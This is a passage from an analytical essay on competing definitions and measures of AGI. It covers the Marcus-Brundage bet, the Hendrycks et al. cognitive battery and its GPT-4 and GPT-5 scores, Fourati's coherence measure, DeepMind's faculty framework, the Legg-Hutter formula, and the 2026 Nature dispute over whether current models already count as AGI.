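| The most proficient people | Write Pulitzer-calibre books; write Oscar-calibre screenplays; make Nobel-calibre scientific discoveries; turn mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check |

The first two groups contain only six tasks, so a system has to do at least two from the last group to reach eight. Eight may be a reasonable mark for a bet about very capable AI, but hardly any human could reach it, so it can't be a minimum requirement for general intelligence.

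The rules address some weaknesses of other tests. Ten separate systems don't count, although developers may adapt a system to each task with modest resources, such as a million dollars of computing and ten weeks of one person's work. The judges decide whether a task is feasible, so AI doesn't fail just because nobody tried, as might happen with *Montezuma's Revenge*. This flexibility makes the result less exact, since people can disagree about whether a screenplay deserves an Oscar. Marcus and Brundage left out physical tasks, such as cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen, so that the bet wouldn't depend on progress in robotics.

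Brundage will donate $20,000 to charity if AI falls short by the end of 2027, and Marcus will donate $2,000 if it succeeds. To break even on average, Brundage would need about a 91% chance of winning (20,000 ÷ 22,000). Forecasters on Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave him a 17% chance in early 2025.

### The AGI Society's comparison

On 10 September 2026, the AGI Society compared Astra with a wide range of proposed tests, including the coffee test and the Marcus-Brundage tasks. The list also included Nils Nilsson's employment test, in which machines have to do the jobs people are paid for, and the Lovelace Test, in which a machine has to create something its designers can't explain from how they built it.

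The comparison shows that few of the tests on the list had been run on Astra. For both the Lovelace Test and Turing's imitation game, the society could cite only evidence from earlier GPT models. Astra had many scores on newer benchmarks, but they varied widely. OpenAI reported 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of advanced mathematics problems, and 41.4% on AutomationBench.

The society also warned against crediting one system with another's achievements. OpenAI had just announced a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about the equations of fluid flow. A more capable internal model had produced the proof, and Astra had helped formalise and check it. Metaculus guards against the same mistake by requiring a single system.

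### Claims that can turn out to be false

Defenders of benchmarks can admit these faults and still point out that a benchmark makes it possible to prove a claim wrong. If someone announces that AGI has arrived without defining it, as the AGI Society found that Jensen Huang of NVIDIA and Greg Brockman had done in September 2026, no result can show that they are wrong. Sceptics can be just as vague by saying after every success that the machine still doesn't really think. A test chosen in advance commits both sides to what would count as being wrong. ARC Prize had to admit that it was wrong about how many actions AI would need, and either Marcus or Brundage will lose their bet.

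This is an advantage over looser definitions, but a test can directly refute only predictions about its own results. The claim that a passing system is generally intelligent depends on the test's construct validity, which Chollet wanted benchmark makers to establish by checking how well passing predicts success at other things.

In the Epoch AI study *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from the research organisation's own work. None met Epoch's standard for an employee, including the two that led its index of AI capabilities. One organisation's tasks are a small sample of human work, but they show that the best benchmark results of late 2026 did not guarantee competence in an ordinary office job.

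## Defining AGI by a battery of human cognitive tests

Psychologists usually judge a person's abilities with a battery, a set of different tests that covers such things as vocabulary, memory and speed. In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) propose defining AGI with a similar battery. They count an AI system as AGI if its mental abilities at least equal a well-educated adult's in both versatility (the breadth of its abilities) and proficiency (how good it is at each).

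This battery is the most developed attempt to correct the main fault of single scores, which is that a model can do well on one kind of test and still lack other abilities. Training a model on pattern puzzles, for example, won't do much to help it recognise a voice or remember last week's conversation. The paper's 33 authors include Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern machine learning; Kevin McGrew, a psychologist who helped to develop the theory behind the battery; and Gary Marcus, who usually criticises claims about AGI.

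### The Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory

The battery follows the Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory, named after the psychologists Raymond Cattell, John Horn and John Carroll. Fourati (2025) explains in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* that the theory arranges human mental abilities in three layers. The top layer is the g factor. The middle layer contains broad abilities, such as reasoning about new problems, acquired knowledge and processing speed. The bottom layer contains dozens of narrow abilities, such as remembering a short list of words.

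Psychologists found these layers in patterns of test scores. In an invented example, a vocabulary test and a general knowledge test correlate at 0.7, as do two kinds of pattern puzzle, but each verbal test correlates with each kind of puzzle at only 0.4. All the correlations are positive, which is the basis for g. The stronger correlation within each pair suggests that its two tests share something the other pair lacks, so a psychologist would infer two broad abilities.

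Nearly all major IQ tests now follow the theory, at least loosely. Hendrycks and colleagues call it the most empirically validated model of human intelligence, though they also cite psychologists who have criticised it.

### How the scoring works

The battery has ten domains worth 10 points each, so the total is a percentage, and a system needs 100% to count as AGI. Each domain divides its points among narrower abilities. Induction, or finding a rule from examples, is worth 4 points. The authors test it with two private sets of pattern puzzles like those in IQ tests, and award up to 2 points for puzzles described in words and up to 2 for puzzles shown as pictures. For each form, a system gets no points if it does worse than the average person, 1 point from the 50th percentile, and 2 points from the 90th, which corresponds to an IQ of about 119.

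Other items are all or nothing. For example, a system earns 4 points for not inventing facts, but only if its rate of made-up answers on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, is below 5%.

Hendrycks and colleagues define AGI by tasks rather than a fixed set of questions. They name existing benchmarks for many of the tasks, but they usually treat a good score as necessary rather than sufficient, and they want graders to use the best tests available at the time. Graders can therefore replace a benchmark that has become too easy, but the definition is less exact because two graders may give the same system different totals. Hendrycks and colleagues accept this imprecision and leave readers to decide whether a grader's judgement is reasonable.

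### The scores of GPT-4 and GPT-5

The authors graded two of OpenAI's models, GPT-4 from 2023 and GPT-5 from 2025:

| Domain (10 points each) | Example of a task | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Explain what a positive externality is | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find the typing errors in a long document | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Solve a problem in calculus | 4 | 10 |
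| On-the-spot reasoning | Plan a trip that meets several conditions | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Put a list of nonsense words in order | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Recall a story two days later | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List many uses for a pencil in a minute | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Spot what is missing from a picture | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Write down what a speaker says | 0 | 6 |
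| Speed | Copy out a passage quickly | 3 | 3 |
| Total | | 27% | 57% |

GPT-5 lost only one point in the first three domains, where training on huge amounts of text can help a model most. It scored zero on long-term memory storage. To test this, a grader gives the system some information, lets it work on other things for the equivalent of at least two days, and then starts a new session. In one task, the system reads a 3,000-word story and must later answer questions about the plot. In another, a user asks it to always use the Oxford comma, and it must still do so a week later without a reminder.

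Hendrycks and colleagues think this weakness is easy to overlook because companies have found ways around it. For instance, a model can hold an entire codebase in its working memory, so it may seem to have learned the code. But holding that much text takes a lot of computation, and the approach fails on tasks that require weeks of accumulated experience.

As of August 2026, Hendrycks and colleagues' project website still listed scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5. Newer models would probably do better on some items. GPT-5.6 scored 136 on TrackingAI's pattern puzzles, above the 119 needed for full marks on induction, where GPT-5 got 2 of 4 points. GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 suggest that it might also earn the single point for adapting to rules that change without warning. Neither result is evidence about long-term memory storage, GPT-5's worst domain.

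### High scores without common sense

A system with brilliant scores and poor common sense can't be an AGI by this definition, because it has to pass everything. How many points it would lose depends on which items count as common sense. General knowledge includes 2 points for common sense, with written questions such as what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete. Visual processing tests intuitive physics by asking whether the events in a video are possible. Failing that task costs 2 points, because a system earns 4 points for visual perception if it is good at all five perception tasks, but only 2 if it fails one. A system that failed both kinds of item and passed the rest would score

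100 − 2 − 2 = 96%

Several other items also draw on common sense. They cover sentences like the one about the trophy and the suitcase (1 point), working out what other people know or believe (2), keeping a sense of location in a room (1), and visual reasoning, which includes imagining how to move objects (2). A system that failed these as well would score

96 − 1 − 2 − 1 − 2 = 90%

So the definition excludes such a system, but anyone who saw only its total would think it was very close to AGI.

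A more serious problem is that the suggested tests may fail to detect weak common sense. GPT-4 already earned both points for common sense, and so did GPT-5, although GPT-5 sometimes told people to walk to the car wash. In PIQA, one of the two benchmarks for this item, the test-taker chooses which of two methods would achieve a practical goal. The required score is 85%, but PIQA's creators reported that people get about 95%, so a machine can pass with three times as many errors as a person.

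The definition allows a stricter grader to use questions like that one instead. The test of intuitive physics is already stricter. It requires a score above 85% on IntPhys 2, and every model in the original study scored far below that.

### Weights and averages

Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that giving every domain the same weight is a choice. In people, on-the-spot reasoning strongly predicts results on other mental tests, which would be a reason to give it more weight. The researchers decided against this because the correlation may not hold for AI systems. They say the equal weights reflect their agnosticism about which abilities matter most, and that other weights could be reasonable.

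The choice makes a large difference to GPT-5. It earned 29 of the 30 points for knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics, or 97%, but only 28 of the other 70, or 40%. If those three domains made up half the total, its score would be

0.5 × 97% + 0.5 × 40% = 68%

If the three memory domains made up half the total instead, GPT-5 would score 48%. A forecaster therefore can't take its score of 57% to mean that it had come 57% of the way to AGI.

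However, the weights don't affect whether a system is an AGI. A system with full marks in every domain scores 100% under any weights, and a system that falls short in any domain with nonzero weight scores less than 100%. The method of averaging doesn't affect whether a system is an AGI either, though it greatly affects scores below 100%.

Hendrycks and colleagues use the arithmetic mean, which adds the ten domain scores and divides by ten. The geometric mean multiplies them and takes the tenth root, so a single very low score has a much larger effect:

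| Domain scores | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|
| Nine at 100%, one at 0% | 90% | 0% |
| Nine at 100%, one at 10% | 91% | 79% |
| All ten at 90% | 90% | 90% |

The arithmetic mean gives the first and third systems the same score, though one can't do some things at all and the other is slightly weak at everything. Hendrycks and colleagues discuss nearly the same case, a system that scores 90% overall but 0% for long-term memory storage. They say it would have a kind of amnesia that severely limited it, so they recommend publishing the scores for all ten domains and not just the total.

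### Fourati's coherence measure

Fares Fourati, a researcher at King Abdullah University of Science and Technology in Saudi Arabia, thinks that the total itself should reflect such failures. His objection to the arithmetic mean is that it lets strength in one domain make up for weakness in another, whereas general intelligence requires at least adequate ability in all of them. He uses a formula that covers a whole family of averages:

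M(p) = ((s₁^p + s₂^p + … + s₁₀^p) ÷ 10)^(1/p)

Here s₁ to s₁₀ are the ten domain scores. When p is 1, the formula gives the arithmetic mean. As p gets smaller, low scores count for more. The formula approaches the geometric mean as p approaches 0 and gives the harmonic mean when p is −1. Fourati's coherence measure is the average of M(p) over all values of p from −1 to 1.

| | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | Harmonic mean | Coherence measure |
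|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 27% | 0% | 0% | 7% |
| GPT-5 | 58% | 16% | 0% | 24% |

The 58% is one point higher than the total in the current version of *A Definition of AGI*. GPT-5 scored zero in one domain, so its geometric mean should be zero, not 16%. Fourati replaces zeros with a tiny positive number so that the formula still works, and a millionth of full marks would give 16%. Replacing the zero with 1% would give a geometric mean of about 39% and a coherence measure of about 36%. No test could distinguish a memory score of a millionth from one of a hundredth, so the exact figure of 24% means little.

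Fourati also tried raising GPT-5's score for long-term memory storage from 0% to 30% while leaving everything else the same. This adds 3 points to the arithmetic mean but, by his formula, would raise the coherence measure from 24% to about 55%. He regards this sensitivity as an advantage because it directs attention to whatever is holding a system back. Much of the increase, though, comes from the storage score no longer being close to zero.

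Fourati supports his measure by noting that GPT-5's 24% is closer than 58% to its results on ARC-AGI-2, which were 18% and 10% for two versions of the model. But a percentage of puzzles solved and a percentage of human abilities are different quantities, and similar numbers could easily be a coincidence. Gemini 3.1 Pro reached 77% on the same puzzles a few months later, but that doesn't show that its abilities were three times as balanced as GPT-5's.

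The result also depends on how finely someone divides the abilities. Fourati shows this by applying the geometric mean within the domains. GPT-5's score for auditory processing then drops from 60% to almost zero, because it can transcribe speech but scored nothing for rhythm or music. He concludes that even 24% is too generous. The drop could also mean that the method is too harsh, since with enough subdivisions almost anyone would have a zero somewhere.

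#### Whether one missing ability rules out general intelligence

Fourati argues that human abilities depend on one another, so a serious deficit in one usually impairs the rest. This is often true, but amnesia is an exception. In 1953 a surgeon removed parts of Henry Molaison's brain to treat his epilepsy, and Molaison could no longer form lasting memories of new facts and events. When psychologists tested him two years later, his IQ was 112. He would have scored close to zero for long-term memory storage, so his geometric mean would have been very low, but it would be strange to deny that he was generally intelligent.

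Defenders of the stricter measure can point out that Molaison needed other people's care for the rest of his life, and that he acquired his language and knowledge before the operation, when his memory still worked. A language model is somewhat similar because it learns an enormous amount in training and then largely stops learning. Whether that disqualifies it depends on whether AGI requires the ability to think about most things or the ability to manage without help for months, and researchers cannot settle that by choosing how to average test scores.

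### Human categories and machine abilities

CHC theory describes how abilities vary among people. If abilities group differently in AI systems, the battery may count one weakness several times. The version of GPT-4 that Hendrycks and colleagues graded couldn't process images or sound, so it lost all 20 points for visual and auditory processing, and another 8 for working memory of pictures, of sounds, and of links between them. That one limitation accounts for 28 of the 73 points it lost.

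The tests may also measure something different in a machine than in a person, as the failures of measurement invariance in IQ tests suggest. Several items ask for as many ideas or words as possible in 60 seconds. A person's speed shows how easily they can retrieve what they know, while a model's speed also depends on how powerful its computers are.

Hendrycks and colleagues partly anticipate the objection. They agree that human correlations may not hold for machines, and they don't regard good results on pattern puzzles as a sign of an AI system's overall intelligence. They also describe the ten domains as deeply interdependent, with many tasks drawing on several at once. This justifies their caution about weights, but it doesn't establish that these are the right ten domains for a machine.

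The battery doesn't need that assumption if it is only a checklist. If AGI simply means an AI that can do the mental tasks a well-educated adult can do, a list of human abilities is the right place to start, however those abilities are connected inside a machine. On this reading, the theory is useful because it helps make the list complete, but it gives no reason to expect that a system with nine of the ten abilities will soon have the last.

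### Questions that a model can guess or may have seen

Some readers objected to the battery's sample questions. One task is to watch a film and answer questions about it, such as whether a dwarf in *Avengers: Infinity War* is taller than the superhero Thor. A commenter put several of these questions to DeepSeek without showing it the films, and it got some of them right. The commenter concluded that a model with no vision could score well.

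The paper's rules prevent that mistake, because a system that can't process the film doesn't earn the point. Hendrycks and colleagues also say that solving their examples doesn't mean a system has solved the task. But the criticism shows that famous films are a bad choice of material. Their plot summaries are all over the internet, so even a model that can watch video might answer from what it has read. An unreleased film would work better.

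The same commenter estimated that about 30% of the problems came from sample exams that the College Board, an American testing organisation, published around 2014. That seems too high. The paper credits the College Board for only three sample questions, all in calculus, although for some others it gives only a link to the source. The worry about contamination is still reasonable, because a system can earn 6 points for science, social science and history through the College Board's Advanced Placement exams, and many past papers and practice questions are public.

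Hendrycks and colleagues make marks on these exams conditional on checks for memorisation. They advise graders to rephrase questions or write similar new ones, and they keep their own pattern puzzles private. These are good precautions, but how well they work depends on how thoroughly each grader follows them.

### Tools and parts of a system

Graders must turn off external tools, such as internet search, for the tests of long-term memory storage and invented facts, because a model that looks everything up might seem to have a better memory than it does. The questions on current affairs do allow search.

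One critic asked why the paper disallows search but lets GPT-5 reason in writing before it answers. Written reasoning also uses a strength, producing text, to make up for a weakness in logic. The paper gives some grounds for treating workarounds for memory differently. They take a lot of computation, they fail over long periods, and looking up a fact in a database is no substitute for learning from experience. But it gives no general rule for deciding which aids count as part of the system.

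The critic also imagined an AI made of four parts, each stupid on its own but intelligent together when they exchange thoughts, and claimed that it would fail the battery. Nothing in the paper implies this, since graders turn off only external tools, and Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that a future system might store its memories in a separate module. But the example does expose a gap, because the paper doesn't explain how to distinguish an internal memory module from an external database.

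### Who meets the standard

Few adults would score 100%, even though the definition's standard is a "well-educated adult." Only one person in ten would get full marks for induction. A perfect score also requires competition-level geometry, some multivariable calculus and an ear for music. Hendrycks and colleagues explain that 100% represents a highly proficient person who has mastered every domain, not just someone with a degree.

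The LessWrong essay *if your agi definition excludes most humans it sucks*, which predates the battery, argues that people are the standard examples of general intelligence, so a definition that most of them fail must be wrong. It proposes two lower standards instead: a "strong" AGI can do everything an average person can do on a computer, while a "weak" AGI has only human-level reasoning and may lack abilities such as long-term memory or perception. GPT-5's profile is much closer to the weak kind than its 57% score suggests.

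The objection is fair if the battery is meant to define general intelligence. A blind professor would lose all 10 points for visual processing and most of the 4 for visual working memory, and would fail for reasons unrelated to how well she thinks. The objection is weaker if the battery only describes a level that would be convincing in a machine. Someone can set a high standard so that nobody will doubt a system that meets it, without implying that everything below it lacks general intelligence.

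Hendrycks and colleagues argue for basing the definition on humans because humans are the only existing example of general intelligence. They admit that their questions are in English and not culturally neutral, and that they leave out physical skills. Under a definition based on humans, a very capable AI with an unfamiliar combination of abilities could still fail. An IQ threshold has the opposite fault, since a narrow system can pass it.

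### Google DeepMind's framework

In March 2026, Google DeepMind published a plan for a different battery, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026). It argues that existing proposals, including the one by Hendrycks and colleagues, don't cover all of human cognition and don't compare systems with people rigorously enough. The second criticism is partly justified, because only some of the pass marks in *A Definition of AGI* come from human results. Others, such as 85% on PIQA, are just round numbers.

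The DeepMind team also uses ten categories, which it calls faculties. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition and executive functions. Metacognition is a system's knowledge of its own thinking, such as knowing when it is likely to be wrong. Executive functions include planning and resisting a habitual response. The other two faculties, problem solving and social cognition, combine several basic ones. School subjects such as mathematics don't have their own category.

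To assess a system, researchers would first give it a wide range of private tasks that an independent group had checked. They would then give the same tasks, with the same instructions and tools, to a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, and work out what percentage of the sample the system outperformed in each faculty. The result is a profile of ten percentiles with no total. This avoids the argument about averages, although researchers still have to combine several tasks into one score within each faculty.

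Burnell and colleagues describe several possible profiles but don't choose one as the definition of AGI. A system below the human median in any of the ten faculties would probably struggle with some real situations. A system above the median in all ten would be likely to do well in many situations. A system at the 99th percentile in all ten could match almost anyone in the sample, though the researchers would want further checks before drawing conclusions.

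A definition based on the middle profile would also exclude most people, because different people are strong in different faculties and few beat half the sample in all ten. If scores in the ten faculties were normally distributed and every pair had a correlation of 0.5, only one person in eleven would be above the median in all of them. If the scores were unrelated, it would be one in 1,024. Requiring full marks on everything would exclude far more people.

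The two proposals also differ on speed and tools. Hendrycks and colleagues make speed one of their ten domains. Burnell and colleagues want researchers to measure speed in every faculty but don't count it as a separate faculty, because it depends partly on hardware and network connections. Burnell and colleagues would also test a whole system with its built-in tools, since companies often don't disclose how the parts work and users never use the model on its own. A system with a good memory database might do well on their memory tests, whereas Hendrycks and colleagues would test its memory without external tools.

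Burnell and colleagues acknowledge the drawback that the same model would seem more intelligent with better software around it. They compare this to deciding that a person has become more intelligent by picking up a calculator. GPT-6 Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3 show how large the effect can be.

The framework had no results when it appeared, and its charts show hypothetical systems. Burnell and colleagues found large gaps in the available tests of metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition. In *Measuring progress toward AGI*, Burnell and Kelly (2026) announced a public competition on the website Kaggle to create the missing tests. Hendrycks and colleagues' battery is rougher, but graders can already use it. GPT-5 got full marks on its mathematics section and none for remembering what happened two days earlier.

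## Whether every definition of AGI is arbitrary, and what depends on the choice

Anyone who defines AGI by a battery of tests has to choose the abilities, their weights and the pass mark, and could nearly always have chosen differently. But a definition can use a good criterion even if its exact boundary could have been somewhere else, so these choices don't make every definition of AGI arbitrary.

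### Vague boundaries and arbitrary criteria

Most countries treat people as adults from the age of 18. The exact boundary is a convention, because people mature gradually and a law that said 17 or 19 would be about as sensible. Age is still a reasonable criterion, because people generally become more mature as they grow up. A law that treated everyone born on a Tuesday as an adult would use an arbitrary criterion, even though its boundary would be sharp.

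A definition of AGI that compares systems with adults must set a criterion, such as pattern puzzles, paid work or learning new skills, and a boundary, such as outperforming 50% or 60% of adults. For many purposes the exact boundary matters little, as long as some systems clearly pass and others clearly fail. Choosing the wrong criterion is a more serious mistake, because setting the boundary carefully won't correct it.

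In *Levels of AGI*, Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) expected that 100 experts would give 100 related but different definitions. According to Scientific American, they dealt with the vague boundary by proposing a scale from "No AI" through "Emerging", "Competent", "Expert" and "Virtuoso" to "Superhuman". With a scale, people don't have to agree on the day AGI arrives. They still have to choose which tasks to test, and Morris and colleagues described what a suitable set of benchmarks would need without supplying one.

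Geoffrey Irving, chief scientist of the UK's AI Security Institute, compares the approach to AGI with driving to the San Francisco Bay Area. From far away, the direction is clear and nobody needs to know exactly where the border is. On arrival, people disagree about it. One passenger may say they arrived at the county line, while another says they won't have arrived until they can see the bay.

In *The term AGI is almost useless at this point*, Helen Toner describes AGI as a "fuzzy cloud". She argues that when people used the term in the early 2000s to point away from narrow AI, AGI was distant enough that the details didn't matter. Now that AI is closer to it, the term turns out to cover many related ideas.

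The LessWrong post *Disagreement on AGI suggests it's near* argues that people dispute what counts as AGI only when they are close to it, so the dispute may be evidence that AGI is near. One reader replied that people also disagree heavily about what the Second Coming will look like, so by the same logic it must be upon us. The parody is fair, because people may also disagree about something that nobody ever described clearly. The disagreement about how to define intelligence is also old. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* cites a survey from about two decades ago that collected more than 70 definitions.

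Irving's comparison also assumes that everyone is driving to the same place. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, by J. E. Aguilera Briones, argues that DeepMind's levels, the battery of human abilities and Chollet's learning efficiency are three different quantities, not three estimates of the same one. In the days of Deep Blue, a broader system would probably have counted as progress on all three. Today a company can improve a model's exam results without improving its memory or its ability to learn.

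Aguilera Briones suggests that AGI has some features of what the philosopher W. B. Gallie called an essentially contested concept, such as art or democracy. People who understand these words keep disagreeing about them, partly because calling something art or a democracy is a form of praise. More facts about a painting may not settle whether it is art. But some definitions of a contested concept are still clearly wrong, such as defining a democracy as a country with a coastline.

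### The Legg-Hutter measure

Mathematics might seem to offer a way out. In 2007 Legg and Hutter published a measure of intelligence that doesn't mention human abilities at all. Kenny Easwaran, commenting on Daily Nous, calls it the best case he knows of for a universal kind of intelligence. An agent's score is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| π | The agent, described by how it chooses each action from what it has observed so far |
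| μ | An environment, such as a maze or a card game, that responds to actions with observations and rewards |
| V(π, μ) | The total reward the agent can expect in that environment, on a scale from 0 to 1 |
| K(μ) | The length in bits of the shortest program that simulates the environment on a chosen computer, the reference machine |
| Σ | The sum over all environments that a computer can simulate and whose total reward stays within the scale |
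| Υ(π) | The agent's intelligence |

Each extra bit halves an environment's weight. A 10-bit program gives an environment a weight of 1/1,024, and a 20-bit program gives it about one in a million. An agent therefore gets most credit for doing well in simple environments, but it needs to do well in a great many to get a high score. The formula has no pass mark, because it treats intelligence as a matter of degree. As with Chollet's formula, nobody can calculate the score exactly.

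The formula still involves a choice, because its scores depend on the reference machine. Suppose one machine needs 5 bits to simulate a maze and 8 to simulate a card game, while a second needs 8 for the maze and 5 for the card game. Agent A scores perfectly in the maze and zero at cards, and agent B does the reverse. Counting only these two environments, A's total is 1/32 on the first machine and B's is 1/256, so A is eight times as intelligent by this measure. On the second machine, B is eight times as intelligent as A.

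A program that translates from one machine's language to another's has a fixed length, so switching machines can't change any environment's K by more than that length. The change matters little when K runs to millions of bits and the translator is short. But the formula puts K in an exponent, where a difference of 100 bits changes a weight by a factor of about 10 to the power of 30.

Jan Leike and Hutter himself worked out the consequences in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015). A prior here is the set of weights that a reference machine gives to environments before the agent has seen anything. They constructed machines with bad priors, including some that give most of the weight to an environment that punishes any departure from a chosen behaviour. If that behaviour is repeating one useless action forever, and the environment rewards it generously, an agent that does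 nothing else can score arbitrarily close to the maximum. They concluded that Legg-Hutter intelligence is "entirely subjective".

A defender could insist on a simple, natural machine instead of such a contrived one, which would remove the absurd cases. But someone would have to judge which machines are natural, and that judgment would also decide which environments count most. Chilson and Schwitzgebel's doubts about reducing general intelligence to a single scale therefore apply even to a measure that does not refer to humans. The formula is still useful because it states precisely the idea that intelligence is success across many environments.

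### The dispute in *Nature*

In a February 2026 comment in *Nature*, the philosopher Eddy Keming Chen and his colleagues Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks argued that current language models already have general intelligence. They accept that the boundary is vague and that "any exact threshold is inevitably arbitrary", as Daily Nous quotes them. But they say people can recognise clear cases without one. For example, humans have general intelligence and pocket calculators don't.

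They start from a common informal definition of AGI as a system that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can. Such a system needs breadth, which is ability in several domains such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning, and depth, which is strong performance in each. Erika Johnson, writing for the University of California, explains that they don't require perfection, mastery of every task, humanlike thinking or superhuman abilities.

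They then sort the evidence into three tiers. The first is ordinary literacy and conversation, at about the level of the Turing test. The second is expert work, such as achieving gold-medal results in academic olympiads and solving doctoral-level problems in several fields. The third is revolutionary scientific discovery, which few humans achieve. They think the best models have reached the first two, and that people credit one another with general intelligence on much weaker evidence.

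Pointing to clear cases is a good answer to anyone who demands an exact threshold. It is less helpful with a jagged system, one that is strong at some tasks and weak at others, because clear cases only help us classify systems that resemble them in the relevant ways. A model resembles a person when it explains a poem, but perhaps a calculator when it fails at something outside its speciality, and we can't determine from the examples which resemblance matters more.

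The philosophers who discussed the comment on Daily Nous also found its definition unstable. The four scholars dismiss the demand for a body as human-centred bias, and point out that people would call an alien intelligent even if it communicated only by radio. Daniel Story replied that their own definition is human-centred because it refers to what humans can do, which includes controlling their movements. The scholars could exclude movement from the "cognitive" tasks, but then their definition depends heavily on what counts as cognitive. *Turing cycles* (2026) identifies another shift, from "general intelligence" to "Artificial General Intelligence", as if the two terms were interchangeable.

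On autonomy, the four scholars compare a language model to the Oracle of Delphi, which could be intelligent even if it only answered questions. Will Conner objected that general intelligence may well require forming new goals in unfamiliar situations, and that their comment gives little argument against this. They disagree about the criterion for general intelligence. An oracle that never acts on its own could meet a criterion based on knowledge and still be unable to run Gubrud's factory.

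#### Whether the same evidence means the same thing

Tim Maudlin, another philosopher on Daily Nous, argues that the scholars' demand for equal standards ignores relevant information. A shopper can tell at a glance that the apples in a grocery store grew on trees, but a glance is no longer enough once the shopper learns that many people have been making convincing imitation fruit. Similarly, the same answer can be better evidence of intelligence in a person than in a language model, because we know that other people have brains like ours and that engineers built language models to produce humanlike text.

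Maudlin also uses the old example of an enormous lookup table that stores a suitable reply to every possible conversation. It would pass any typed test, but he thinks nobody would call it intelligent. The example shows that behaviour doesn't guarantee intelligence, but it doesn't establish that language models are lookup tables, and their success on unpublished puzzles is evidence against that. Maudlin's argument from the fruit is stronger because it concludes only that closer inspection is needed.

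Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus expand on their *Nature* reply in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*. They accuse the four scholars of mistaking success on benchmarks for flexible competence in the real world. In their view, a benchmark isolates a narrow skill under controlled conditions, so even many good scores may not show what a system will do when the situation is new or the goal changes.

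They support this with a comparison of how people and models judged the reliability of news sources. The two often reached the same classification, but people tended to withhold judgement or lower their confidence when the evidence was incomplete, while models classified confidently even when the material was explicitly uncertain. A test that recorded only the final classification would have missed this difference. The comparison is good evidence that matching answers can come from different ways of judging, though it covers one kind of task and models available by 2025.

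Their economic evidence is weaker. They cite Daron Acemoglu's estimate that AI would raise total factor productivity, a measure of how efficiently an economy uses its workers and capital, by no more than 0.66% over ten years. They find so small a gain hard to reconcile with general intelligence. But productivity also depends on how quickly firms adopt a technology and what they use it for, so a generally intelligent system could still add little to it.

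Quattrociocchi and colleagues also say that the four scholars weakened the meaning of AGI, which had long stood for robust competence across many environments. They treat economic definitions as another recent change, although Gubrud's 1997 definition already concerned machines that could replace people at work. They cite Legg and Hutter's measure as an example of the older standard, but that measure counts only the rewards an agent earns, not the underlying processes that Quattrociocchi and colleagues want evaluators to examine.

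#### Feser's objection

Feser (2026), in *No, AI does not have human-level intelligence*, tests the definition in *Nature* against traditional rules of logic. He considers it circular if "cognitive" task means a task that requires intelligence. He also considers it too broad, because it doesn't distinguish intelligence from a good imitation. A miner who defines gold as a yellow metal can't use that definition to prove he has found gold, since pyrite is yellow too.

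His third complaint is that the definition lists the effects of intelligence rather than its essence. Water is clear and liquid at room temperature, but he considers these features effects of what water is. He thinks the essence of intelligence is the ability to form abstract concepts, combine them into propositions and reason logically from one proposition to another. Mathematics and science follow from those capacities, and brain damage or immaturity can prevent a person from showing them.

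Feser adds that we already know AI only simulates intelligence, because we know how it works. He compares AI to a stage magician's tricks, which can become more convincing but never become real magic. A computer, he argues, processes symbols by their physical form and never by their meaning, so more training can only improve the imitation. Salvaggio (2026), in *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*, also criticises functionalism, which has influenced AI since Turing and is the theory of mind behind the *Nature* comment.

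The charge of circularity is the easiest to answer, because the four scholars could replace the word "cognitive" with a list of tasks. The argument about simulation is more serious, but simulating something can sometimes produce the real thing. Simulating a storm doesn't produce a storm, but a machine that imitates mathematicians can produce a valid proof. Feser needs to show that simulating intelligence, like simulating a storm, doesn't produce the real thing.

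A reader of Feser's blog asked whether there is anything a computer will never be able to do because it lacks real intelligence. If there isn't, Feser could be right about minds even if machines did every job that people do. His objection is therefore mainly about whether such machines would understand anything, and someone who defines AGI by broad competence can leave that question open.

### Announcements that AGI has arrived

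Before the *Nature* comment, Agüera y Arcas and Norvig made a similar claim in *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here* (October 2023). They argued that the models of the time had already achieved the most important parts of AGI, and predicted that people would look back on these models decades later as its first true examples. They listed serious flaws, including invented citations and mistakes in simple arithmetic, but thought that only a superintelligence could be free of every flaw that people also have.

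This is a fair reply to critics who demand perfection, but not to those who ask only for the reliability of an ordinary adult, since a person who often invented court cases would not keep a job as a lawyer. Agüera y Arcas has since given a more general account in Poggio Lab's *Interview Blaise Agüera y Arcas*, where he describes intelligence as prediction, which need not depend on any particular material. On this account, language models have real intelligence, but so do far simpler living things, so the account can't be used to decide where AGI begins.

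In March 2026 the podcaster Lex Fridman defined AGI as an AI system that could start, grow and run a technology company worth more than a billion dollars, and asked Jensen Huang, the head of NVIDIA, when it would arrive. Huang said he thought we had already achieved AGI. But he noted that Fridman hadn't required the company to last, so on Huang's reading an app that was briefly worth a billion dollars could be enough. He gave AI agents no chance of building another NVIDIA.

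Neither Huang nor Greg Brockman defined AGI in the announcements they made in September. Brockman had earlier put progress towards AGI at 70 to 80%, and without a definition, nobody can tell whether he had come to think more highly of the systems or had changed what he meant by the term.

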